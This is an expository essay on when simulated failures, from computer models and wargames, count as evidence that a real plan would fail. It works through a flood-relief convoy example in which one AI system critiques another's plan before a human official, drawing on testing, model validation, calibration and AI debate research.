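# Simulations and wargames as evidence that a plan would fail

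## What does it mean to test a plan that cannot be carried out?

A simulated failure is a run of a computer model, or a play of a wargame, in which a plan misses its stated goal. Engineers, military staffs and emergency planners produce such failures on purpose, because someone often has to accept or reject a plan before anyone has seen it work. A critic who expects the plan to fail has no real failure to point to, and so offers a simulated one. Whether that failure should be believed depends on how the simulation relates to the world and on what the critic takes it to prove.

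Suppose a flood has cut off a town. An AI system proposes sending water in 40 trucks and promises that all of them will arrive within 48 hours as long as at least one of the two roads into the town stays open. A second AI system, acting as critic, runs the plan in a computer model of the road network and closes the valley road at hour six. In the simulation, the trucks turn round, take the hill road and queue at a narrow bridge, and the last one arrives at hour 57. The trucks have been late only in the simulation, and an official who understands logistics less well than either AI system has to decide whether to send the real convoy.

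The official cannot test the plan without carrying it out. The flood happens once, a rehearsal now would use up the 48 hours, and a rehearsal in a dry week would show little about wet roads. Other plans are hard to try first because they are irreversible, or because a trial would hurt people or take too long. Automated driving has several of these problems. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that developers would need hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that their cars kill no more often than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence, and road testing exposes other road users to the failures the testers are looking for.

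Some parts of an untestable plan can usually be tried, though. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, including the road, the other traffic, and the steering and brakes. Any of these may be real while the rest are simulated. For example, a physical car can drive among virtual pedestrians. The official could likewise send one loaded truck over the hill bridge and time it. That would be a real test of one part of the plan, but it would not show what happens when 40 trucks reach the bridge together.

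### Running the thing itself

Software testing is the familiar case of testing by failure, but it is a misleading comparison. Meyer's *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) defines testing this way: "To test a program is to try to make it fail." On this view, a passed test is almost no evidence of quality, because even ten million runs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, while a failed test falsifies the claim that the program is correct. Meyer quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

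A crash in software testing is such a strong falsification because the tester runs the same code the customer will get. In the convoy dispute, the critic runs a model of roads and trucks, using the plan only as instructions for the model. The simulated arrival at hour 57 is therefore a prediction of failure rather than an actual failure like the crash, and it depends on every assumption in the model.

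Even a failed software test can mislead, because the criterion for telling a pass from a failure, which programmers call an oracle, may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for measuring AI models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In some of them, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and so rejected code that worked. The convoy critic has the same problem. If 39 trucks arrive on time and the fortieth comes an hour late, the plan has failed to meet its stated goal even though the town has its water.

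### Simulators, digital twins and wargames

A simulator is a computer model that software steps forward in time to work out what would follow from given starting conditions and actions. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates the model from the scenario, which consists of the starting conditions, assumptions and sequence of events for a particular run. In the convoy case, the speed of a loaded truck on a wet slope is part of the model, and the closing of the valley road at hour six is part of the scenario. The distinction helps because a critic can get either one wrong, and the official would check them differently, by asking a truck driver about the slope and a hydrologist about the road.

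A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that results from the virtual copy inform decisions about the physical original. A twin of the district's roads, fed by river gauges and traffic sensors, would reflect a lane closure from this morning. It would still need checking, because the National Academies warn that a physical system can enter states far from those its modellers envisaged when they first checked the software, and a flood may well be such a state.

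In a tabletop wargame, people play the sides in a conflict or crisis, and umpires or rules decide what their moves achieve. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) requires that the players' decisions shape events and that events shape their decisions. Software may compute the results of the moves, but people must make the decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also makes this distinction, and classifies an exercise in which an automated system makes the decisions as simulation-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

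The British handbook describes a real case similar to the invented convoy. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 vessels to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The army then reworked its mobilisation and cross-Channel plans, as it should after a useful warning, so nobody ever saw the original plan fail. People who act on a simulated failure usually lose the chance to confirm it. Grierson's result was presumably persuasive because an official could check a shortage of ships against a register without believing anything else in the game.

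Any simulator can be checked in two ways. Verification tests whether the software correctly computes the intended model, and validation tests whether that model matches the real world well enough for a stated use. Verification should catch a programming error that makes the convoy simulator count the bridge queue twice. If the model assumes that drivers need no sleep, the code can still compute it correctly, so only validation will catch the mistake. Both NASA and the National Academies define validation relative to a model's intended uses, so a road simulator that a city validated for planning rush-hour traffic is not automatically valid for trucks in a flood.

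NASA also defines a "domain of validation", the region of inputs in which a model's results compare well with real data or another accepted reference. The more common phrase is "domain of validity", which here means the range of conditions in which somebody has checked the simulator against real data. A user can enter a rainfall outside that range, and the program will still return an arrival time to the minute.

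Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real system, which may not include everything that matters. For example, convoy software can reproduce driving times to within a few minutes without modeling fuel. Fuel would then be an unmodeled factor, something that affects the real outcome but is missing from the simulation. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Some of it is harmless. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a camera recording beside its simulated counterpart, in which the car, the road markings and the image itself look different. They note that whether any of these differences changes the outcome of a test needs separate investigation.

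The gap between simulation and reality can make a verdict wrong in either direction. A simulator that is harsher than reality produces false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in the real world, while a gentler one produces false confidence by showing success where the real plan would fail. The critic's run could be a false alarm. If real drivers would cross the bridge faster than simulated ones, the town loses its water because of a queue that occurred only in the simulation. The planner will probably answer with a successful run of its own, which could give the official false confidence. The frequency of false alarms has to be measured, and Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which failures found in simulation carried over only partly to the physical vehicle.

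### The judge between two systems

The official's predicament is a standard problem in AI safety. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that humans may be unable to judge efficiently what AI systems do once those systems match or exceed human abilities. Debate is one proposed remedy. In the zero-sum version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question. Training a system to win gives it an incentive to invent things, so Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, proposes that debaters back factual claims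 with evidence the judge can check, such as a program the judge can run. Bowman also allows a judge who has seen no fully satisfactory case to stay at 50-50.

An official can check a simulated failure by rerunning the program and watching the trucks arrive late again. This settles a dispute about what the program does, but not one about what would happen on a real road. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters could narrow a disagreement over a long deterministic simulation to a single step that the judge can check. That would help catch a critic who misreports a run, but it wouldn't correct a simulator that assumes drivers never sleep.

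Experiments on debate give grounds for some hope and some caution. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but mostly failed to help weaker AI models in the same role. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the method where answers can be checked afterwards, but an untried plan has no known answer to check against. The argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch limits the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and it suits settings where a few mistakes do little damage, whereas the official has only one convoy to send.

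### Can fail, will probably fail, is bound to fail

"The plan fails" is ambiguous, and the official should make the critic specify which of three claims it is defending. The plan is supposed to cover a set of conditions, *W*, which consists of every pattern of weather, traffic and closures that leaves at least one road open. The planner has promised success in all of them. The plan *can* fail if it fails in at least one condition in *W*, is *bound* to fail if it fails in all of them, and will *probably* fail if the conditions in which it fails have a combined probability of more than half.

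Computer scientists who study automated planning call a plan weak if it has some chance of reaching its goal and strong if it is guaranteed to reach it (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003, *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*). A critic who says the convoy can fail denies that its plan is strong, while one who says it is bound to fail makes the much bolder claim that the plan is not even weak. The paper also defines a plan that works by trial and error, which always keeps a possibility of finishing and reaches the goal whenever it does finish. A driver who tries one ford after another until the water is low enough is following such a plan. The driver could still miss a 48-hour deadline, because the definition sets no limit on the number of tries.

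One credible run is enough to show that the plan "can fail". The closure at hour six must be possible and must lie within *W*, which it does because the hill road stays open. The simulated trucks must follow the plan as written, and the late arrival must be what would really follow from that start. The official only has to trust the parts of the simulator that the run depends on, chiefly how fast trucks cross the bridge and how long they wait for it. If those parts are accurate, the planner's universal promise is false, however many successful runs the planner can produce.

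The same run gives almost no support to "will probably fail". The critic may have searched through thousands of scenarios to find it, as a good tester should, but a failure found that way doesn't show how common failures are. To support a claim about probability, the critic needs to make many runs, with closures and weather drawn at their real rates, and report all of them. Suppose it makes 1,000 such runs and the convoy is late in 620. The estimate is 62%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error covers only the random variation from sampling. If the simulated trucks are all a tenth too slow, every run is biased toward lateness, and adding more runs won't correct that.

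No number of sampled runs can establish "bound to fail", since the next one might succeed. The critic needs an argument that covers every condition, and the useful run is the most favourable one. Suppose both roads end at the same bridge, engineers allow one truck across every 90 minutes, and the run assumes dry roads, tireless drivers and no breakdowns. The fortieth truck still starts across 58.5 hours after the first, which the official can confirm by multiplying 39 by 1.5. If nothing in the real world could speed up the crossing, every real convoy will be late. An official should be suspicious of a storm in a run offered as proof of certain failure, because choosing bad weather only helps a critic show that the plan can fail.

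What a single counterexample shows therefore depends on what the planner claimed. If the planner had said that the convoy would arrive on time in nine cases out of ten, the run that ends at hour 57 could be accurate in every detail and still not contradict the claim. A planner who promised that the trucks would always arrive within 48 hours can also narrow the claim, saying that they will do so unless the valley road closes in the first day. That is an honest revision, and the official then needs to find out how often the road closes, for which the district's flood records are a better guide than either system's simulator.

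## When does a failure in a model imply a failure in the world?

The official can learn from the flood records how often the valley road closes, but not whether a closure would really make the trucks late. To show that it would, a critic has to connect the simulator run to the real road, and can try to do this in four ways. The critic can try to show that everything the model allows could also happen in the world, or that the convoy misses its deadline by more than the simulator could be wrong. A critic who can do neither may still be able to show that the simulator rarely predicts failure for sound plans, or point to a cause of the failure that the official can confirm without any simulator.

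In the run, the valley road closes at hour six, and the trucks turn round and reach the hill bridge at hour 15. The 40 trucks cross one at a time, taking an hour each, and the last one then drives two more hours to the town, arriving at hour 57 (15 + 40 + 2). Each example below makes its own assumption about how well these numbers match the real road.

### Models that allow too much or too little

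Computer scientists who check chip and software designs have worked out the most exact version of the first argument. A large design has too many possible states for a computer to examine each one, so researchers check a simplified model instead. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) simplifies the design by merging states. The model can move from one merged state to another if any original state in the first can move to any original state in the second. This lets the model do everything the design can do, and usually more. If the model can't break a requirement, the design can't either. But a failure in the model may not be possible in the design, because it may depend on a path that exists only because states were merged. Clarke and colleagues call such a failure spurious.

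One example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and is required to always turn red again eventually. If a modeller merges green and yellow into one state called "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the light in the model can stay at "go" forever. The model therefore breaks the requirement, even though the real light always returns to red.

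A model can also err by allowing too little. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) contrasts over-approximation, which adds new paths while keeping the original ones, with under-approximation, which restricts the paths. An under-approximating checker might follow a program's own paths for only the first 50 steps. If the program crashes at step 30, the crash is real, but a program that passes all 50 steps could still crash at step 51. An over-approximation gives trustworthy proofs of safety because it includes every original path, but a failure it finds may lie on a path that the model added.

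Clarke and colleagues developed a procedure for telling real failures from spurious ones. It starts with a coarse model that merges states of the original design, and a program searches that model for a failure. If there is none, the design is correct and the search ends. If the program finds one, it tries to retrace the failing path in the original design, and reports a real error if it succeeds. Otherwise, it finds the shortest opening stretch of the path that no real execution could follow, splits the merged state where that stretch ends to remove the false path, and searches again. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that false paths of other lengths can survive this refinement and need further rounds. Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which was too large for the existing checkers they tried. After three refinements,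 the method found a subtle error.

The same thing can happen in the convoy dispute. Suppose the critic didn't know how long a loaded truck takes to cross the bridge, so the model allowed anything from 15 minutes to an hour. In the late run, all forty trucks take the full hour. The official calls the district engineer, who says a crossing takes an hour only in the dark, when someone has to walk ahead with a lamp, and never more than 30 minutes by day. The model merged day and night, much as the other one merged green and yellow. If the trucks reach the bridge at dusk, ten cross during ten hours of darkness, 28 cross in the next 14 hours of daylight, and the last two take an hour each after nightfall. The final truck then reaches the town at hour 43, so the arrival at hour 57 was spurious. The refined model still gives every truck the slowest crossing the engineer thinks possible, so if the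 driving times are right, the official has also proved that this closure can't make the convoy late.

The engineer might instead have produced a log from the last flood, in which 40 loaded trucks took 40 hours to cross. A run that uses only the crossing times in that log would be close to an under-approximation. The failure at hour 57 would then be a real possibility, so the critic would have shown that the plan *can* fail.

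The procedure works for chips because the program has access to the whole design and can retrace any path. No complete description of a flooded district exists, so retracing a run there means asking people and consulting records, one step at a time. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), which concerns inquiries into the decisions of automated systems, likewise describes an investigator's fact-finding as the stepwise refinement of a model that starts with no information. The procedure for chips also guarantees an answer for the requirements it covers, whereas an official may call everyone in the district and still not know how long a crossing takes.

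Most simulators of real plans over-approximate in some ways and under-approximate in others. The convoy software may let trucks turn on a road that is too narrow, and also leave out a ferry that could carry some of them. Neither guarantee then applies to the model as a whole. But the critic only needs this one run to be right, and the official can look for the first impossible step in it. Omissions are harder to check for. Every step may be possible and the outcome still wrong, because in reality a police officer would have sent half the trucks to the ferry.

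### A miss larger than the error

Requiring an exact match is usually too strict, since nobody expects a simulator to match a road to the minute. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) defines a looser requirement. One system approximately simulates another if it can match every move of the other with a move of its own, so that their observable outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount, *e*. The two systems are approximately bisimilar if each can do this for the other using the same pairing of their states.

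Girard and Pappas use the bound to prove safety. If everything the model can reach lies farther than *e* from the unsafe region, the real system never enters that region. A critic needs the argument in reverse. The model must end up more than *e* inside the region of failure, and the real system must be able to follow the model to within *e*. The two-way relation supplies this second condition. A one-way relation, in which the model can follow the real system, does not, because a model that can follow anything would satisfy it.

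For an arrival time the rule is simple. If the simulated arrival is never more than *e* hours later than the real one, then

real arrival ≥ simulated arrival − *e*,

and the real convoy misses its deadline whenever the simulated one misses it by more than *e*. With an error of at most 3 hours, a convoy that is 9 hours late in the simulator arrives in reality at hour 54 or later, which is still a failure. If the simulated convoy had been 2 hours late, arriving at hour 50, the real one could arrive as early as hour 47, and the run would decide nothing. Only errors in one direction matter to the critic. A simulator that is sometimes 20 hours too optimistic, but never more than 3 hours too pessimistic, supports the claim of failure just as well.

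It is hard to find a trustworthy value of *e*. Suppose tests with single trucks show that the simulator may be too slow by an hour on the way to the bridge and by half an hour after it. That leaves an hour and a half of the 3 hours for errors at the bridge, which forty trucks cross one after another. The simulation therefore supports the prediction of failure only if its crossing time is too long by at most two and a quarter minutes per truck. If a real crossing takes 45 minutes instead of an hour, the queue alone shrinks by 10 hours and the convoy arrives on time. Because small errors per truck can add up to change the result, a critic who offers a value of *e* should be able to say which tests it came from and how the errors were combined.

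Conformance testing is a standard engineering method for measuring how much a model differs from the thing it represents. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) start the model and the implementation from the same conditions, feed both the same inputs, and search for a case in which the outputs differ too much. They measure differences in time as well as in value, since a controller can produce the right values too late. Their method assumes that testers can always run the implementation, which is reasonable for the car fuel controller in their example, but running the implementation for the convoy would mean sending the trucks.

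Past convoys may serve as a substitute. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hard bound with a probabilistic one. Two systems conform if, given the same input, their behavior differs by no more than a threshold with at least a stated probability. The threshold is estimated from data with conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks past errors. Suppose the district has records of 19 earlier convoys, and the simulator's largest error on any of them was 3 hours. If the new convoy is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that its error exceeds all 19 earlier errors is at most one in twenty. The official can then use *e* = 3 with 95% confidence.

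However, the critic chose the road closure because it made the trucks late, rather than drawing a run at random, and the simulator may be least accurate in that situation. Qin and colleagues recognize this problem. Their main definition suits inputs with a known distribution, but they offer a stricter one for inputs that somebody could manipulate, which requires the threshold to hold for the worst input. Nineteen convoys on dry roads don't establish that the simulator meets this stricter definition.

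Recent work in robotics tries to bound a model's error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a bound that varies with the system's state and the action, and that holds with a stated probability over the whole range of states. For a convoy model, such a bound might be minutes on the plain and hours on the hill. But it covers only the differences between the model and whatever the model is compared with. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, derive a formal guarantee for the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator, which they choose because it closely resembles reality. The guarantee would not account for anything missing from both the model and the simulator.

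*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) says that the decision to move a control policy from simulation to real use currently rests on "unquantified judgment" or on trials of the very policy whose safety is in doubt. The paper's method makes each deployed policy safe with high probability, however inaccurate the simulator is. A bad simulator only raises the number of samples the method needs from the real setting. This suits a robot that its owner updates every week, but a convoy that leaves once provides no such samples beforehand.

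### From a simulated failure to a probability

A simulator without a firm error bound may still have a track record. Let *F* be the event that the real plan fails and *S* the event that the simulator shows it failing. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a real failure once the simulated one is known:

P(*F* | *S*) = P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*S* | not *F*) P(not *F*)]

Suppose 20% of plans like this one fail, and the simulator predicts failure for 90% of the plans that would fail and 15% of those that would work. Out of 1,000 plans, 200 would fail, and the simulator would predict 180 of those failures. It would also wrongly predict failure for 120 of the 800 plans that would work. Of the 300 plans predicted to fail, 180 would really fail, so a simulated failure raises the probability of a real one from 20% to 60%. The official should now expect the convoy to be late,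 but shouldn't treat that as certain.

False alarms matter more here than missed failures. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the figure to 75%, whereas detecting every bad plan would raise it only to 62.5%. The share of all plans that fail matters just as much, as the table shows for a simulator that detects 90% of bad plans.

| Share of such plans that fail | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 15% | False-alarm rate 45% |
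|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 82% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 67% |

With the original rates, a simulated success is stronger evidence than a simulated failure. Of the 700 plans that succeed in the simulator, 20 would fail in the world, so a simulated success lowers the probability of failure from 20% to about 3%. In software testing, a failure is the stronger evidence.

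The rates have to describe how this particular run was produced. A critic who tries many scenarios and presents the worst has a higher false-alarm rate than the simulator's record suggests. It is also unclear which plans count as "like this one". If one relief convoy in five is late, but half of those that set out during a flood are, the same run supports a 60% chance of lateness when the comparison is with all convoys and 86% when it is with those that set out during a flood. The two systems will probably disagree about which comparison to use, and no simulation can settle that.

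A detection rate also treats all failures alike, although a convoy that is 9 hours late in the simulator is more likely to be late in reality than one that is 2 hours late. The official can account for this difference by using the distribution of the simulator's errors. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 hours, a simulated arrival at hour 57 implies a 99.9% chance of missing the deadline, and one at hour 50 implies about a 75% chance. These figures leave out the base rate and depend entirely on what the official knows about the errors.

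### Discrepancy and parameters

Statisticians have a standard equation for that error. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted forecasts that correct for the ways in which a model misses the data even after its users have fitted it as well as they can. As Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, present it, the equation is

*z*(*x*) = *ρ f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

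Here *z*(*x*) is a real measurement under conditions *x*, such as the time a truck took on a certain road. The simulator's output is *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for the parameters the modeller has to estimate, such as a loaded truck's speed. The factor *ρ* rescales the output, and most later papers set it to 1. The term *ε* is random measurement error. The model discrepancy, *δ*(*x*), is the systematic difference between the simulator and reality that remains at the best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat *δ* as an unknown smooth function and estimate it along with *θ*.

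According to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), if *δ* is left out, fitting forces the model onto the data even when its structure is wrong, and the parameters absorb the error. O'Hagan's *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) gives a small example. A machine turns effort *x* into work, ideally at a rate of 0.65, but friction takes a growing share, so the real output is 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*). The simulator leaves out friction and fits a straight line. With 11 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the estimated rate is 0.562 ± 0.029. With 91 it is 0.571 ± 0.012, and with unlimited data it settles at 0.565. More data reduces the uncertainty, but the estimate doesn't approach the true value of 0.65. At an effort of 6, beyond the range of the measurements, the line with a rate of 0.565 predicts 3.39 units of work, while the machine delivers 3.

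Including *δ* helps, but for any value of *θ* the modeller picks, some *δ* makes the equation fit perfectly, namely the difference between reality and the simulator at that value. The modeller therefore can't tell from the data alone how much of a mismatch comes from a wrong parameter and how much from a missing process. Suppose the hill road is 30 kilometres long and loaded trucks driving alone take 90 minutes to cover it. All the recorded times would fit a complete model in which the trucks travel at 20 kilometres an hour. They would fit equally well if the trucks travel at 30 and lose half an hour at a checkpoint that the model leaves out.

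Two simulators that fit the same data can give very different results for a convoy of forty trucks. In one, the trucks are slow but can climb one behind another, so the last arrives soon after the first. In the other, a checkpoint spends half an hour on each truck and needs 20 hours to clear them all. A critic could use the checkpoint simulator to show that the convoy would be late, while a planner could use the slow-truck simulator to show that it would be on time, and both could truthfully tell an official that their simulator fits the data.

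Separating a model's discrepancy from errors in its parameters remains an open problem. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls the discrepancy and parameters "fundamentally confounded" unless the modeller makes assumptions about the form of the error, and warns that those assumptions may continue to influence the results however much data is collected. Sung and Tuo quote Kennedy and O'Hagan's warning that it is dangerous to read the fitted parameters as true physical values. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) reduces the confounding with a mathematical constraint that keeps the discrepancy from having the same effect as a change in the parameters. Measuring under several different conditions can also help. For example, on a 10-kilometre road with a similar checkpoint, trucks that are merely slow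 would take 30 minutes, while faster trucks that have to stop would take 50. The simplest remedy is to send someone to see whether there is a checkpoint.

Prediction is less troublesome than explanation when it stays close to the data. In O'Hagan's example, the corrected model predicts well within the range of the measurements, and improves as they accumulate, even though it still gets the rate wrong. It fails outside that range because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there. O'Hagan's remedy is to add knowledge from elsewhere, such as the fact that the loss to friction is zero at zero effort and grows as effort rises. Similarly, according to the *Discussion* of expert assessment in the documentation for MOGP Emulator, a statistical software package, a modeller with only a few observations may have to rely on an expert's beliefs about the discrepancy. A flood convoy of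 40 trucks lies well outside the data of most road models, so a forecast for it includes somebody's opinion about the discrepancy *δ*, even if nobody has written it down. The official should ask both sides to state theirs.

### A cause that the official can confirm

The fourth argument avoids most of these difficulties because it uses the simulator only to find a reason for the failure. Suppose the critic's run shows the convoy stalling at the depot because the plan needs 40 trucks and only 32 are free. The official can telephone the depot manager, and if the manager confirms the number, it no longer matters whether the simulator had the right speeds, weather or map. The shortage of ships in Grierson's wargame was also a cause that could be checked without the simulation.

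Besides confirming the cause, the official must check that it is enough to make the plan fail. With 32 trucks, eight loads have to wait for a truck to come back. If the drive takes 17 hours each way, a truck's second load arrives at hour 51 at the earliest, even with instant loading, and the plan fails. If the drive takes 12 hours, the second load can arrive at hour 36 plus the time for unloading and reloading, and the shortage may be harmless. The official can work this out on paper with only a driving time and an assurance that nobody else can lend eight trucks.

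Evidence from outside the model, such as a truck register or a depot manager's account, is probably the best that a critic can bring to a debate. Bowman proposes that debaters support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, and a truck register is much easier to check than a road model with thousands of lines of code. Such evidence also removes much of the more capable system's advantage, because that system may have built a simulator the official could never audit, but it can't easily dispute what a depot manager says.

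Some failures arise only from a combination of facts. The queue at the bridge may result from the spacing of the trucks, the length of the night and a rule about oncoming traffic, none of which would delay the convoy alone. The official can confirm each fact separately and still need a model to combine them. A good critic will then try to simplify the model until the official can follow it, as in multiplying 39 intervals by 90 minutes at the shared bridge. If the simplified model no longer shows the failure, the failure depends on the details that were left out, and the official must again ask how accurate those details are.

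### The objection that nobody can validate such models

The arguments from margins and probabilities assume that people can learn how far to trust a simulator. In the well-known paper *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) deny that people can do this in the sense that many modellers claim. They say that models of natural systems can be neither verified nor validated, but they use both words more strictly than most engineers do. By verifying a model they mean demonstrating that it is true, and they object to calling a model valid to mean that it accurately represents physical reality. They accept that people can check whether code solves its equations correctly, but this check gives no information about the world.

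Their main reason is that natural systems are open. They give the example of someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home because the person has left after a death in the family. The promise was incomplete rather than strictly false, and no list of conditions could have made it complete. A groundwater model is open in the same way. Its users never know all the properties of the rock, and they apply measurements from small samples to blocks that may be kilometres wide.

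A model that agrees with data can still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other. Oreskes and colleagues especially criticize the practice of fitting a model to half of the data and then "verifying" it on the rest. They write that the model usually fits the second half poorly and the modellers adjust it again, so the check becomes more fitting. They also cite a review of five audits that compared groundwater forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because it had changed in ways they did not foresee.

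Oreskes and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument in the paper's notes. C. F. Tsang proposed validating a model only for a specific process, site or range of use, much as NASA and the National Academies now do. Oreskes and colleagues answer that even then the data fit more than one model, and somebody still has to decide what accuracy is acceptable. Analysts of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain asked only that a model be adequate for its purpose, which was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that the regulations might be inadequate. Ghislain de Marsily and two co-authors said that they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues call this commendably honest, and add that the public will react to it very differently than to talk of verified models.

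Rykiel (1996) reviewed the testing of ecological models and found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that a model can only be shown to be invalid. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that many models are deliberate idealizations that nobody offers as true descriptions, so they need their own theory of validation rather than a theory of how evidence confirms truths. For example, a road simulator that treats every driver as identical is false, but it may still predict the last truck's arrival to within 3 hours.

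De Marsily's answer seems right for the official's purpose. The objection refutes the claim that a simulator proves what will happen, but the official needs only enough confidence to choose between sending the convoy and changing the plan. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that confirmation comes in degrees and that more numerous and varied observations make it more probable that a model is sound, which is all an argument from probability needs.

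The openness of the system casts as much doubt on a simulated late arrival as on a simulated punctual one. Philosophers of science often say that it is easier to refute a theory than to prove it, and Oreskes and colleagues accept a version of this, but it does not exempt simulated failures from the objection. Theories are refuted by observations, and a simulated late arrival is only a prediction.

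The objection is strongest when an error bound comes from ordinary conditions but the plan will run in extraordinary ones, because the failed groundwater forecasts came from models that had matched past data well. It is weakest when the model points to a cause that somebody can check directly. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are most useful "to challenge existing formulations", and a run does this when it prompts the official to count trucks. The planner can still appeal to openness and may answer that somebody would find eight more trucks in a real emergency. The official should then ask who would find them and telephone that person too.

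## How often do failures found in simulation happen in reality?

An official with no record of past flood convoys can still check how accurate simulators have been in other fields. The most useful evidence comes from making a machine or plan fail in a simulator, then repeating the situation physically to see whether it fails again. Such paired comparisons are scarce, even in automated driving, where companies rely heavily on simulation.

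Of the 235 studies of automated driving that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 56 (24%) only measure the reality gap, 103 (44%) only try to reduce it, and 76 (32%) do both. Almost all of them evaluate their results, but few check whether the car would pass the same tests in simulation and in reality. The most common measures concern sensor data and object detection (107 studies) and the car's speed or path (96). Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report how often the car passed or failed, or how often the automation had to give up control.

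Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself make simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Even a small error can exceed the plan's margin. If a convoy would really arrive 15 minutes before the deadline, a simulator that overestimates its travel time by half an hour will wrongly predict that it arrives late.

Correcting an error in a simulator can even make its predictions less accurate. Suppose a convoy simulator makes the drive four hours too long and the queue at the bridge four hours too short. The errors cancel, so its arrival times are right. If a modeller then corrects only the drive, every simulated convoy will arrive four hours too early, yet a study that measured only driving times would show an improvement.

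### Simulated failures repeated on real machines

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) followed individual failures of Drone Response, a system for flying search-and-rescue drones, from a simulator to an airfield test. Their program ran 11,160 simulated flights, varying the stage of the flight, the pilot's commands, the timing and disturbances such as wind. It marked 77 runs as failures, which the researchers reduced to 11 distinct faults.

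They then went through the 11 with the system's lead software architect. In three, the simulated drone had behaved correctly and the pass/fail rules were wrong. The autopilot treats a command to loiter as a command to hold position, but the rules didn't allow for this and reported that the drone was in the wrong mode.

The team tested six of the remaining eight faults on a real six-rotor drone. It left out one because nobody could control the GPS interference outdoors, and another because the test might have crashed the drone. In four of the six tests, the real drone behaved as the simulated one had, which the team counted as reproducing the fault. In one of the four, the drone ignored the pilot's attempt to take control during takeoff. In another, it switched back and forth between flying and landing, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

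The two faults that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone is not supposed to cross. In the simulator, a drone that had crossed it ignored the pilot's command to take over, or obeyed only after landing. The real drone obeyed as intended. Chambers and colleagues attribute the difference to a poor simulation of the geofence, so the false alarms may reflect a flaw in that component more than in the simulator as a whole.

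Four out of six is 67%, but with so few flights the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The figure also leaves out the three mistakes in the rules, which would also have misled a judge who heard that "the simulator found a failure". Counting them lowers the result to four out of nine. The developers themselves had found only one of the confirmed faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. A planner's clean record of real operations may therefore be weak evidence.

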